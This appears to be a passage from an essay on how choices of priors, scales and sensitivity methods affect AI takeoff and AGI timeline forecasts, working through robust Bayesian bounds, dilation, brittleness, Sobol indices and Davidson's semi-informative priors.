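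The table compares the classes, using new calculations from the published range. "Single peak" means that the density of *r* itself has one peak, which can be at the edge of the range.

| Class of priors between 0.4 and 3.6 | Chance that *r* is above 1 | Chance that *r* is above 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform prior only | 58% | 18% |
| Log-uniform with 10% contamination of any kind | 52% to 62% | 17% to 27% |
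| Median 1.2 | 50% to 100% | 0% to 50% |
| Median 1.2 and a single peak | 54% to 100% | 0% to 25% |
| Median 1.2, quartiles 0.69 and 2.08 | 50% to 75% | 0% to 25% |
| The same median and quartiles, and a single peak | 56% to 60% | 16% to 20% |

The contamination class gives narrow bounds because it assumes that 90% of a complete distribution is right. The median class assumes much less, and its bounds are wide because the threshold of 1 falls in a region where the class doesn't constrain how the probability is spread. The bounds in the last row are narrow again, but they are justified only if the modeller can defend the quartiles. Davidson and Houlden argue for a median and a range, but their quartiles follow from the choice of a log-uniform distribution. A modeller who copied those quartiles into a class would therefore be assuming part of what the class is meant to test.

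Berger and O'Hagan found a similar effect in 1988, in an example that Ruggeri reproduces. They fixed the prior probabilities of six intervals and updated on one measurement. The base prior gave the interval from 0 to 1 a posterior probability of 39%. Across all priors with those six interval probabilities (the quantile class), the posterior probability ranged from 21% to 60%. Across only the single-peaked priors in that class, it ranged from 32% to 45%.

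### Single-peaked on which scale?

A median of 1.2 for *r* is also a median of log 1.2 for log *r*. Other percentiles convert in the same way, so quantile classes do not depend on the scale. Neither does a contamination class if *q* can be any distribution. But a density with one peak on one scale can have two on another, because converting it stretches some parts of the range and squeezes others. Requiring a single peak to remove absurd priors therefore makes the class depend on the scale again.

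If the distribution of log *r*, instead of *r*, has a single peak, the priors with a median of 1.2 give a 58% to 100% chance that *r* is above 1. If the distribution of 1/*r* has a single peak, the range is 55% to 100%. These lower bounds differ by only a few percentage points, mostly because the median is fixed.

The log-uniform prior gives exactly the 58% bound on the log scale. It also gives the upper bound for the other threshold, where single-peaked priors on the log scale allow a 0% to 18% chance that *r* is above 2.4. This is because a flat density is the most spread out single-peaked density on this range. A modeller who keeps the range and the median but thinks log *r* is more likely to be near the middle should therefore put the chance of acceleration above 58% and the chance of an *r* above 2.4 below 18%. It is reasonable to think log *r* is more likely to be near the middle when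 the estimate comes largely from multiplying uncertain factors.

### When learning something widens the bounds

In the chess example, the data widened the range but also moved it. In some cases, the new range contains the old one whatever the data turn out to be, which statisticians call dilation. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) illustrates this with two coin flips. Each flip has a 50% chance of heads, but nobody knows whether or how the flips depend on each other. Before the first flip, the chance that the second lands heads is exactly 50%. After the first flip, whether it lands heads or tails, that chance could be anything from 0 to 100%, because the second flip might always match the first or always differ from it.

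The takeoff model has the same structure. Davidson and Houlden draw *r* and *p* (the returns to parallel labour) independently. If a modeller accepts both distributions but not the independence, the chance that *r* is above 1 is still 58%. But if the dependence could take any form, and an experiment then shows whether *p* is above or below its median of 0.3, that chance could be anywhere from 17% to 100%, whichever result the experiment gives. The lower bound occurs when the half of the probability with the observed *p* contains the entire 42% with *r* below 1, which leaves only about 8 of its 50 percentage points for *r* above 1.

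Dilation looks like a serious defect because, as Wasserman and Seidenfeld point out, it conflicts with a well-known Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision. They also cite two researchers who found dilation in an expert system and suggested not gathering the information that caused it.

In a discussion published with the paper, the statistician Constantinos Goutis replied that dilation creates no new uncertainty, because the modeller never knew how the two quantities were related, though this was not visible from the single figure for one of them. Wasserman and Seidenfeld accepted the point and called dilation a diagnostic for hidden indeterminacy. That seems right for the takeoff model too. The 58% was precise only because the question had not yet involved *p*, and a modeller who dislikes the range of 17% to 100% can narrow it by constraining how *p* and *r*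 are related.

Dilation is also less common than the coin example suggests. Wasserman and Seidenfeld show that dilation does not occur in a quantile class if some possible result would favour every value inside the interval of interest over every value outside it. An ordinary measurement of *r* meets this condition for the interval above 1, because a high enough reading would favour every value above 1 over every value below 1.

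Some classes of priors avoid dilation. In *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures*, DeRoberts and Hartigan studied priors that lie between a lower and an upper limit, and showed that Bayes' rule turns such an interval of priors into a similar interval of posteriors. A related class limits how much the ratio between a prior's density and the base density can vary. If that ratio varies by at most a factor of two across the range, the odds of any event stay within a factor of two of the base odds, both before and after data. The probability that *r* is above 1 is then between 41% and 74% before the chess result and between 5% and 18% after it. Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove that, among the standard neighbourhoods of a uniform prior, only density-ratio classes are immune to dilation. Their theorem applies to the log-uniform prior because it is uniform in log *r*.

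The meaning of a range depends partly on why the modeller has one. Wasserman and Seidenfeld distinguish imprecise from indeterminate probabilities. An imprecise probability is an incomplete description of a single distribution that the modeller could in principle work out with more effort. For example, a forecaster with a range of 52% to 62% for acceleration might narrow it after another week of thought. With an indeterminate probability, the set of distributions already describes the modeller's beliefs completely, a position Wasserman and Seidenfeld associate with the statistician Peter Walley. In that case the forecaster can narrow the range only with evidence, and any best guess they gave when asked would be arbitrary.

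### Brittleness

A more radical criticism concerns tiny changes to both the prior and the statistical model. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) shows that two people with almost identical models can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. If the data are continuous and recorded precisely enough, then under weak conditions the posterior estimates from such models cover the whole range of values that the estimated quantity can take in the original model. Collecting more data does not narrow this range.

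The same three mathematicians explain the mechanism with a simple case in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013). The aim is to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 from a single observation of 0.5. In the first model, a parameter *θ* with a uniform prior moves the distribution towards 0 or 1, and the posterior mean is about 0.5. The second model is the same except in a very narrow gap around 0.5, where it makes observations almost impossible unless *θ* is at least 0.999.

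Before the observation, the two models are nearly indistinguishable, and both predict a mean of about 0.5. But the observation falls in the gap, where the second model allows only values of *θ* above 0.999 to have produced it, so that model's posterior mean rises to nearly 1. If the exception were for very low values of *θ* instead, the posterior mean would fall to nearly 0.

The obvious objection is that nobody would believe in a gap exactly where the observation later fell. Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst prior in a robust Bayesian analysis always depends on the data, so this objection would rule out the whole method. The chess example supports their answer, since the contamination that gave the lower bound of 6% was concentrated at 0.83 only because the estimate was 0.83.

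They also tested whether the problem goes away if no distribution in the model can make the data extremely improbable. In their example, the highest prior probability of an event is 50%. If every distribution makes the data equally probable, the highest posterior probability is also 50%, but nobody can learn anything from the data. If the probability of the data can differ from a reference value by up to a factor of 2 in either direction, the highest posterior probability rises to 80%. With a factor of 10, it is 99%. They conclude that there is a trade-off between learning and robustness, since a model can learn only if some of its distributions predict the data better than others.

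The statistician Christian Hennig raised another objection in the comments under Owhadi and Scovel's update to *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*. He suggested requiring smooth or single-peaked densities, and argued that Bayesians can avoid priors that look silly. Owhadi and Scovel replied that, under a related definition of robustness, even a smooth and sensible prior can fail if the true process lies outside the model. But they agreed with another commenter that sorting the data into coarse enough intervals makes the inference robust again, though less able to converge on the truth.

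Brittleness doesn't affect a forecast that comes straight from its priors, because an *ε*-contamination can't move a probability by more than *ε* before any data arrive. It becomes relevant when a modeller updates on finely measured data, and even then it is mostly a reason to choose the class of models carefully. A bound of 0 to 100% across all models within a small distance of the original is a poor guide to what a reasonable person could believe, because the class includes models that nobody would propose before seeing the data.

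### Bounds on a headline forecast

No AI timeline or takeoff forecast from 2025 or 2026 appears to report bounds over a class of priors, although the computer scientist Joseph Halpern recommended sets of priors in his review of an earlier timelines report. Part of the reason is that the bounds can be hard to compute for the more meaningful classes, as Ruggeri notes, and that a takeoff model has to run a simulation for each set of inputs.

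The contamination bounds depend only on the published probability, so calculating them requires no simulation. Davidson and Houlden report a 57% chance of three years of AI progress within one year and an 18% chance of ten years of progress in that time. With 10% contamination of their joint distribution for the four inputs, the ranges are 51% to 61% and 16% to 26%. This assumes that some input values make each outcome certain and others make it impossible.

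Doubts about separate inputs add up. If each of the four distributions has its own 10% contamination and the draws remain independent, only 66% (0.9⁴) of the probability still follows the original model. The chance of three years of progress must then be between 37% and 72%, and the chance of ten years between 12% and 46%. These are outer limits, and the exact bounds may be narrower.

Quantile bounds for one input are also practical to compute. A modeller could keep the distributions of the other three inputs, fix *r* at one value after another, and record the share of runs with ten years of progress in one year. The highest answer for any prior with a median of 1.2 is then the average of the highest share found for *r* below 1.2 and the highest found above it. One reader of the paper has computed a share of about 60% at *r* = 3.6. Putting half the probability there contributes 30 percentage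 points, so the upper bound is at least 30%, compared with the published 18%. Finding both bounds more exactly would require running the published code many times at each of a few dozen values of *r*.

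## Tornado charts and variance shares

A sensitivity analysis can help a modeller decide which inputs to start with when testing the priors in a large model. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, distinguish it from an uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain a forecast is. A sensitivity analysis traces that uncertainty back to the inputs. Tornado charts show the effect of varying one input at a time, while Sobol indices come from varying all the inputs together.

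*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) is a good example because it includes a full set of Sobol indices and documents every input. Tornado charts are easy to compute from the same inputs.

### A takeoff model with two conditions

Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating if computing hardware and the number of human researchers stayed fixed. Tadepalli's model separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the research output that AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks.

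Neither is enough alone. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans eventually hold everything back. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, so the supply of AI labour doesn't grow. A software intelligence explosion therefore happens only if both of these ratios are above 1:

efficiency returns = *g*ₑ / *g*ᵣ

capability returns = *k* · *s* · *g*ₕ / ((1 − *σ*) · *g*ᵣ)

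Here *g*ₑ is the growth rate of efficiency and *g*ᵣ is the growth rate of research staff at leading AI companies. Efficiency returns are the same kind of ratio as Davidson and Houlden's *r*, the returns to software research, but for the cost of running AI instead of training it.

The other inputs concern capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is how long a task takes humans when the AI completes it half the time. The growth rate of this horizon is *g*ₕ, and *s* is the share of that growth that comes from better software. The tail index *k* describes how quickly the amount of research work falls off as tasks get longer. With *k* at 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The substitution elasticity *σ* measures how well plentiful output on some tasks can make up for scarce output on others,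 with zero meaning that it can't.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth, *g*ₑ | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | Log-normal |
| Research input growth, *g*ᵣ | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | Log-uniform |
| Time-horizon growth, *g*ₕ | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | Log-normal |
| Software share of horizon growth, *s* | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | Uniform |
| Tail index, *k* | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | Log-uniform |
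| Substitution elasticity, *σ* | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | Uniform |

The growth rates are continuous yearly rates, so 0.69 means doubling every year. A log-normal distribution is bell-shaped on a log scale and has no hard limits, so the ranges for the two log-normal inputs cover the middle 95% of the probability.

At the baseline values, efficiency returns are 1.07 and capability returns are 3.45. Both conditions hold, though the efficiency condition holds only narrowly. Tadepalli then draws the six inputs independently 200,000 times. Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%.

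Tadepalli states that the 49% is the share of draws from distributions chosen to span the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. Even for someone who accepts the model, the data are too noisy to support a precise probability. This caveat is more useful than a general warning about uncertainty because it makes clear that the 49% depends on the choice of distributions.

### Making a tornado chart

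*A Primer on Spreadsheet Analytics* (2008) explains how to make a tornado chart. The modeller first runs the model with every input at its baseline and marks the output with a vertical line. The modeller then chooses a low and a high value for one input, runs the model at each while keeping the other inputs at their baselines, and draws a horizontal bar between the two outputs. After repeating this for every input, the modeller sorts the bars with the longest at the top, which gives the chart its funnel shape.

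In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires the smaller of the two returns to be above 1, so that is a natural output to chart. The paper has no tornado chart, but its ranges are enough to calculate the bars:

| Input | Smaller return at the low value | Smaller return at the high value | Length of bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 0.49 | 2.35 | 1.86 |
| Research input growth | 1.44 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
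| Each of the other four | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0 |

Four of the six inputs have no bar. Each affects only the capability returns, which start at 3.45 and stay above 1.07 when any one of the four moves to the end of its range. A reader of the chart could reasonably ignore all four.

Lowering *k* to 0.52 reduces the capability returns to about 1.4, and lowering *σ* to zero reduces them to about 1.35. Doing both reduces them to about 0.54, which prevents an explosion however fast efficiency improves. A chart that changes one input at a time can't show this interaction, in which the effect of changing two inputs together differs from the sum of their separate effects. In the full simulation, the capability condition fails in about 15% of the draws.

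*Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, 2024) gives a simple medical example of the same problem. The model in the example calculates the probability of a disease from the probabilities that two tests come back positive. Changing only one of the test probabilities hardly affects the result, but raising both makes the calculated probability of disease much higher.

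The length of each bar also depends on the range the modeller chooses for that input. If we vary every input in Tadepalli's model by 10% in each direction, the bars for efficiency growth and research input growth are both about 0.21 long. With the published ranges, the efficiency growth bar is almost three times as long as the research input growth bar. In its guidance on cost estimates, the US Government Accountability Office says that varying inputs by a subjective percentage is not a valid sensitivity analysis, and that analysts should document where each range comes from (*Identifying Factors for the Sensitivity Analysis*).

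A tornado chart uses only the baseline and the two ends of each range, so it doesn't show how likely the values in between are. For example, the bar for Davidson and Houlden's *r* would run between the outputs at 0.4 and 3.6 whether the prior was uniform in *r* or in 1/*r*, even though only the first prior makes it more likely than not that progress will accelerate. The chart therefore suits a modeller who has an optimistic and a pessimistic value but no basis for a distribution.

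The scale can still affect the chart through the baseline. A modeller who puts the baseline for *r* in the middle of its range would use 2.0 on the ordinary scale and 1.2 on a log scale, and this difference would change the bars for the other inputs.

### Varying all the inputs together

Saltelli and colleagues use geometry to show how much a one-at-a-time analysis leaves out. With three inputs, the possible combinations form a cube with the baseline at its centre. Moving one input to the end of its range reaches the middle of a face, not a corner. Every point the analysis visits therefore lies within the largest sphere that fits in the cube, which fills about half of the cube's volume. The equivalent share is only 0.25% for ten inputs and about 8% for Tadepalli's six.

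This argument treats all parts of the cube as equally important, which is not quite fair if the modeller thinks extreme combinations are unlikely. It also doesn't matter for a linear model, in which an input has the same effect whatever values the other inputs take. But when Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers, they could confirm that the model was linear in only about 7% of cases. About a third of the papers still varied one input at a time.

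Modellers have understandable reasons to vary one input at a time. Any change in the output must then come from that input, and modellers often trust their baseline and don't want to move far from it. Saltelli and colleagues also suggest a less flattering reason, that varying everything at once can produce an inconveniently wide range of results.

Some other charts partly solve the problem. A spider chart uses several values for each input, so it can show a curved relationship that the two ends of a tornado bar would miss, but it still varies one input at a time. A heat map varies two inputs together. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, point out that heat maps quickly become impractical, because capturing every two-way interaction requires a separate analysis for each pair of inputs. Six inputs would need 15 heat maps, which would still leave out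 interactions among three or more inputs.

A global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs at once and measures how much each one affects the output. Kozlova and Yeomans count a Monte Carlo simulation as a global sensitivity analysis only if the modeller also studies how the inputs relate to the outputs. By that standard, Davidson and Houlden's simulation is an uncertainty analysis. Their example runs with low, middle and high values vary one input at a time, so they aren't a global sensitivity analysis either.

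Kozlova and Yeomans describe Monte Carlo filtering for models with a yes-or-no result. The modeller sorts the runs by result and checks whether an input has a different distribution in each group. Tadepalli similarly sorts the draws by efficiency growth and counts the explosions. Explosions occur in practically none of the slowest fifth of draws but in 85% of the fastest fifth. Efficiency growth in the fastest fifth is above about 1.29, which is higher than any value of research input growth in the simulation. The efficiency condition therefore always holds in that group, and only the capability condition can prevent an explosion.

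### First-order and total Sobol indices

Sobol indices divide the variance of the output among the inputs. If *Y* is the output and *X*ᵢ is one of the inputs, the first-order index of that input is

*S*ᵢ = Var(E[*Y* | *X*ᵢ]) / Var(*Y*)

E[*Y* | *X*ᵢ] is the average output when *X*ᵢ has a particular value and all the other inputs still vary. The index is high if this average changes a lot as *X*ᵢ changes. The index is also the share of the output's variance that learning *X*ᵢ exactly would remove on average.

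The total index includes the input's interactions with the others. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, give the first form below, and Hossain, Sidje and Mostafa (2025), in *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis*, give the second:

*T*ᵢ = E[Var(*Y* | *X*₋ᵢ)] / Var(*Y*) = 1 − Var(E[*Y* | *X*₋ᵢ]) / Var(*Y*)

Here *X*₋ᵢ means every input except *X*ᵢ. The total index is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if we knew all the other inputs.

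Suppose an event happens only if two fair coins both land heads. Its probability is 1/4 and its variance is 3/16. Learning that the first coin landed heads raises the probability to 1/2, and learning that it landed tails lowers it to 0. The variance of this updated probability is 1/16, a third of the total, so each coin has a first-order index of 1/3. The remaining third comes from the coins' interaction and counts toward both coins' total indices, which are therefore 2/3. If the event instead happens when the coins land differently, learning one coin leaves the probability at 1/2. All the variance then comes from the interaction, so each coin has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1.

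Modellers usually estimate the indices by simulation. Hart and Gremaud describe a method that starts with two independent sets of random draws. For each input, the modeller copies the first set but replaces that input's values with those from the second. Comparing the outputs from these sets gives both indices. With *N* draws in each set, a model with six inputs needs 8*N* runs.

Tadepalli codes an explosion as 1 and any other result as 0, then calculates the first-order indices:

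| Input | First-order index |
|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 0.45 |
| Research input growth | 0.11 |
| Tail index | 0.02 |
| Substitution elasticity | 0.02 |
| Software share of horizon growth | 0.01 |
| Time-horizon growth | 0.00 |
| All inputs except efficiency growth, learned together | 0.24 |

Learning efficiency growth exactly would remove 45% of the variance, compared with 24% for learning the other five inputs together. Tadepalli concludes that better data on efficiency would do the most to settle whether an explosion is plausible. Even knowing efficiency growth exactly would not settle the question alone, because 55% of the variance would remain, as much as a forecaster would have if the chance of an explosion were about 84% or about 16%.

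The paper doesn't list total indices, but the most important one, for efficiency growth, can be calculated from the last row. Learning the other five inputs removes 24% of the variance, so the total index of efficiency growth is 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. Its first-order index is 0.45, and the difference of 0.31 comes from interactions with the other inputs. Removing that 31% of the variance requires learning efficiency growth and at least one other input.

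Much of this interaction arises because the output is yes or no. If the output is the logarithm of the efficiency returns, efficiency growth accounts for 85% of the variance and research input growth for 15%, with no interaction. If the output is whether the efficiency returns are above 1, the shares are about 63% and 10%, and interaction accounts for the remaining 27%. The inputs and their distributions are the same in both calculations, so variance shares from two models are comparable only if the models have the same kind of output.

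### Averaging four estimates of efficiency growth

The distribution with the highest index combines four published estimates of how fast efficiency improves:

| What the estimate measures | Yearly growth rate | Doubling time | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to run AI at a fixed score on a science test | 1.17 | 7.1 months | 1/2 |
| Computing power needed to train language models to a fixed performance | 0.99 | 8.4 months | 1/6 |
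| Computing power needed to train image classifiers to a fixed performance | 0.92 | 9 months | 1/6 |
| Training improvements that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 7.7 years | 1/6 |

The first estimate gets the most weight because it is the only one that measures the cost of running AI. Tadepalli uses the weighted average of the growth rates, 0.92, as the median of the log-normal distribution. The distribution's standard deviation, 0.40 on a log scale, is the weighted average of the spreads of the four estimates.

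But we could equally naturally average the same estimates as doubling times, since two of them began as halving times for computing power, which are the same as doubling times for efficiency. The table below recalculates the results with the same weights and the same spread of 0.40, changing only the scale of the average. The last column is the first-order index of efficiency growth for the efficiency condition alone, so it differs from the published 0.45, which covers both conditions.

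| Average taken over | Median efficiency growth | Chance that the efficiency condition holds | First-order index of efficiency growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rates | 0.92 | 56% | 0.63 |
| Logarithms of growth rates | 0.71 | 34% | 0.62 |
| Doubling times | 0.38 | 3% | 0.51 |

An explosion requires the efficiency condition to hold, so the published share of 49% would fall to at most 34% with the second average and at most 3% with the third. The index barely changes between the first two rows, although the probability falls by more than 20 percentage points. Even in the third row, efficiency growth is by far the more important of the condition's two inputs. The indices correctly identify the input that deserves the most attention, but they are almost useless for detecting that its median could have been very different.

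The 0.09 estimate causes nearly all of the disagreement. It comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, but most of it came from changes that help more at larger scales. Without those changes, the gain was about 2.6-fold over the whole period.

The estimate of 0.09 lowers the average growth rate from 1.08 to 0.92. It dominates the average doubling time, because it corresponds to 7.7 years and the other estimates are all nine months or less. Without this estimate, all three methods give a median of about 1.08 and a chance of about 70% that the efficiency condition holds.

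Tadepalli's reason for pooling linearly is that pooling the distributions on a log scale would give more weight to estimates with narrower intervals, but the 0.09 estimate has no published interval, so the paper borrows one from the estimate for training language models. This is a fair objection to that kind of pool, which would give the 0.09 estimate an effective weight of about 27% instead of 17%. It doesn't rule out a simple average of the logarithms, which keeps the stated weights and gives the 34% in the table.

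We can better defend the published result by getting almost the same answer without averaging on any scale. Suppose we pick one of the four estimates at random, according to the weights, and then draw a growth rate from that estimate's own distribution. The efficiency condition holds in about 57% of such draws, and converting the distributions to doubling times doesn't change this figure. This mixture also represents the disagreement between the estimates better than a single log-normal distribution around 0.92, which gives almost no probability to growth as slow as 0.09.

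The 56% is less arbitrary than it looks from the three averages, but it still depends on whether the slowest estimate should be included in the mixture. Leaving it out raises the chance from 57% to 69%. A reader who thinks the estimate measures something other than the cost of running AI has a good reason to leave it out.

The scale used for averaging also affects the policy advice. Tadepalli suggests that a regulator could prevent an explosion by limiting efficiency progress, and calculates that lowering the baseline efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough. If the baseline came from averaging logarithms, efficiency returns would already be 0.83, and the model would predict no explosion even without a limit. The finding that efficiency is the likely bottleneck is much more robust to the choice of average. Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of the published draws, and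 both alternative averages would increase that share.

### Priors on the capability inputs

The distributions also change the results for capability returns, which are 3.45 at the baseline values but have a median of 2.01 in the simulation. The drop occurs because the baselines do not lie in the middle of the distributions, and it reflects no new evidence.

The log-uniform distribution for *k* has a median of 0.99, which is 25% below the baseline of 1.31. The uniform distribution for *σ* has a median of 0.415, below the baseline of 0.61. This raises 1 − *σ* from 0.39 to 0.585 and so lowers the capability returns by a third. The software share's median of 0.51 is 11% above its baseline, which partly offsets these reductions. Together, these changes bring 3.45 down to about 1.9, close to the simulated median.

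The substitution elasticity has the weakest evidence of the six inputs. Tadepalli notes that nobody has estimated it for AI research, and takes the baseline and the top of the range from GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation. Economists often work with the exponent (*σ* − 1)/*σ* instead of *σ*, and this exponent appears in the model's formula for combining research tasks, so it would be the obvious alternative scale for a flat prior.

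But a flat prior on that scale is impossible, because the exponent goes to minus infinity as *σ* approaches zero. It is −0.2 when *σ* is 0.83, −9 when *σ* is 0.1 and −99 when *σ* is 0.01. Probability can't be uniform over an infinite range and still add up to 1. A log scale has the same problem, since the logarithm also goes to minus infinity as *σ* approaches zero.

Cutting off the range of *σ* just above zero makes a uniform prior over the exponent possible, but the results then depend heavily on the cutoff. This prior gives a 91% chance that *σ* is below 0.1 if the cutoff is 0.01, and a 53% chance if it is 0.05. The published prior, uniform over *σ*, gives 12%.

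This choice has a larger effect than one might expect from the elasticity's index of 0.02. If *σ* were exactly zero and the other inputs kept their distributions, the capability condition would hold in about 57% of the draws instead of 85%, and the share of draws with an explosion would fall from 49% to roughly a third. A prior with most of its weight near zero would give nearly the same result. The index is low partly because the uniform prior puts little weight on values near zero.

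Another scale favours an explosion. The elasticity affects capability returns only through the factor 1/(1 − *σ*), which runs from 1 to about 5.9. A uniform distribution over that factor would nearly double the median capability returns, but the share of draws with an explosion could not rise above 56%, because the efficiency condition would fail as often as before.

### Testing the distributions behind the indices

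Neither a tornado chart nor a Sobol index shows whether the ranges and distributions behind it are sound. Saltelli and colleagues consider it desirable for a sensitivity measure to reflect the range and shape of each distribution. I agree when the distributions represent real knowledge, but when a distribution is a guess, the index depends on that guess.

*New statistical methodology for second level global sensitivity analysis* (2019) deals with this by treating the input distributions as uncertain. It assigns a probability to each candidate distribution and measures which inputs' distributions most affect the ordinary sensitivity indices. The modeller can then concentrate on those inputs and leave the rest at a reference distribution. For efficiency growth, the candidates could be the distributions from the three averages, though someone would still have to decide how probable each one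 is.

Hart and Gremaud avoid that decision by searching for the small changes to the input distributions that would alter an index the most. Their method needs no extra runs of the model, because it reweights the existing ones, giving more weight to runs whose input values become more common under the changed distribution.

The same reweighting could show how a headline probability depends on the prior, if the new distribution is close enough to the old one. Averaging logarithms in Tadepalli's model would lower the median efficiency growth from 0.92 to 0.71, and about a quarter of the original draws are below 0.71. Averaging doubling times would lower it to 0.38, and only about 1.4% of the original draws are below that. Fewer than 3,000 of the 200,000 draws would then represent half of the new distribution, so it would be better to run the simulation again.

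## The semi-informative priors report and its reviewer

Davidson and Houlden chose one model and asked readers to vary its inputs. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, an earlier forecast for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson (2021) varied the model as well as the inputs. He estimated how likely it was that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036, given that nobody had by the end of 2020. AGI here means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

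Davidson deliberately ignored what AI systems could do. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who heard only how much time, labour and computing power had gone into the field and that it had not yet produced AGI. The result was a starting point for a forecast and is now mainly of historical interest. Davidson's disclosure is still unusual. He showed how the answer changes with nearly every choice he made, and he published the academic reviews with his replies.

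### From Laplace's rule to four inputs

Davidson begins with the rule of succession, which Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule treats each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown chance *p* of producing AGI, and puts a uniform prior on *p*. After 64 years without AGI, it gives a 20% chance of AGI in the next 16. The Jeffreys prior gives 11%.

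Both priors are hard to accept, because they imply a 50% chance that the first year of research would produce AGI. The uniform prior also implies a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. That figure falls to 83% if a trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if it lasts a month. Doubling times and growth rates raise the same problem. A prior that is flat in the chance per month is not flat in the chance per year, and it gives a 92% chance of success in the first year.

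By 2020 this difference had almost vanished, because 64 years of failure had outweighed it. The formula below gives a 19.8% probability of AGI by 2036 with yearly trials and 20.0% with monthly ones. The excessive optimism about the first trial still inflated both figures.

Davidson's solution is to keep the trials but let the modeller choose four inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Laplace's rule | Davidson's main choice |
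|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, *f* | Chance that the first trial produces AGI | 1/2 | 1/300 |
| Virtual successes | How firmly to hold that estimate as trials fail | 1 | 1 |
| Regime start-time | When failures start to count as evidence | 1956 | 1956 |
| Trial definition | What counts as one attempt | A calendar year | Three alternatives |

A modeller who switches from years to months now lowers *f* to match, and the forecast stays the same.

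### The formula for one virtual success

With *v* virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after *n* failures is 1/(1/*f* + *n*/*v*). Each failure lowers this chance more when *v* is smaller. Davidson considers values of *v* between 0.5 and 1 reasonable. When *f* is 1/300, this choice only moves the forecast between 3.6% and 4.2%.

Setting *v* to 1 gives a simple formula. The next trial fails with probability (1/*f* − 1 + *n*)/(1/*f* + *n*), and the one after it with probability (1/*f* + *n*)/(1/*f* + *n* + 1). When we multiply these probabilities over *m* trials, each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (1/*f* − 1 + *n*)/(1/*f* − 1 + *n* + *m*). Subtracting this from 1 gives

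P(success in the next *m* trials) = *m* / (1/*f* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

With 64 failures and 16 trials to come, this is 16/(1/*f* + 79):

| First-trial probability | Calculation | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 16/1079 | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 16/379 | 4.2% |
| 1/100 | 16/179 | 8.9% |

These match Davidson's published figures. The formula also shows why decades of failure should barely affect someone who always thought AGI would be hard. With *f* at 1/1000, ignoring the 64 failures would raise the forecast only from 1.5% to 1.6%. Under Laplace's rule, ignoring them would raise it from 20% to 94%.

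Davidson chose *f* by comparing AGI with other kinds of achievement. The record of scientific fields pursuing ambitious technologies suggested 1/300 as a conservative estimate and 1/50 as an optimistic one. The rate at which mathematicians resolve notable conjectures suggested about 1/170, and the rarity of technologies that transform work and society suggested an upper limit of 1/130. He considered all these arguments fairly weak and thought others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated explainer, warns that the framework depends very heavily on this input.

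His preferred range for *f* runs from 1/1000 to 1/100. In a new calculation, spreading probability evenly over this range and updating on the 64 failures gives 5.6% if the prior is uniform in *f*, 4.2% if it is uniform in log *f*, and 3.0% if it is uniform in 1/*f*. The last scale is natural because 1/*f* − 1 is the median number of years until AGI. The choice of scale therefore matters, but less than moving *f* from one end of its range to the other.

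### Changing what counts as a trial

If each calendar year is one trial, 1957 and 2020 count as equally good opportunities to develop AGI, although far more people worked on AI in 2020. Davidson therefore also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far, or as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system.

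Using percentages is a choice of scale. It gives equal ratios of effort the same chance of success, which Davidson defends by arguing that nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the effort required. When he tested Laplace's rule with each researcher-year as a trial, he got a 71% chance of AGI by 2036.

For the researcher-year version, Davidson assumes that his calendar-year prior suits a field whose workforce grows at 4.3% a year, the long-run average for US research. He puts growth in AI research at about 11%, so each year contains roughly 2.5 times as many trials as it would at 4.3%. The 64 failures become about 160, and the 16 future trials become about 40. With *f* still at 1/300, the formula gives 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%.

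The version based on computing power requires more guesses, including how much compute equals a researcher-year and how much companies will spend. With *f* at 1/300, this version gives 7% if the largest training run by 2036 costs $100 million and 13% if it costs $100 billion. Davidson combines this method with others that use biological estimates of the compute needed for AGI, and arrives at a central figure of 15%.

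| Trial definition | Low *f*, conservative forecasts | Central *f* and forecasts | High *f*, aggressive forecasts | High *f*, aggressive forecasts, late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
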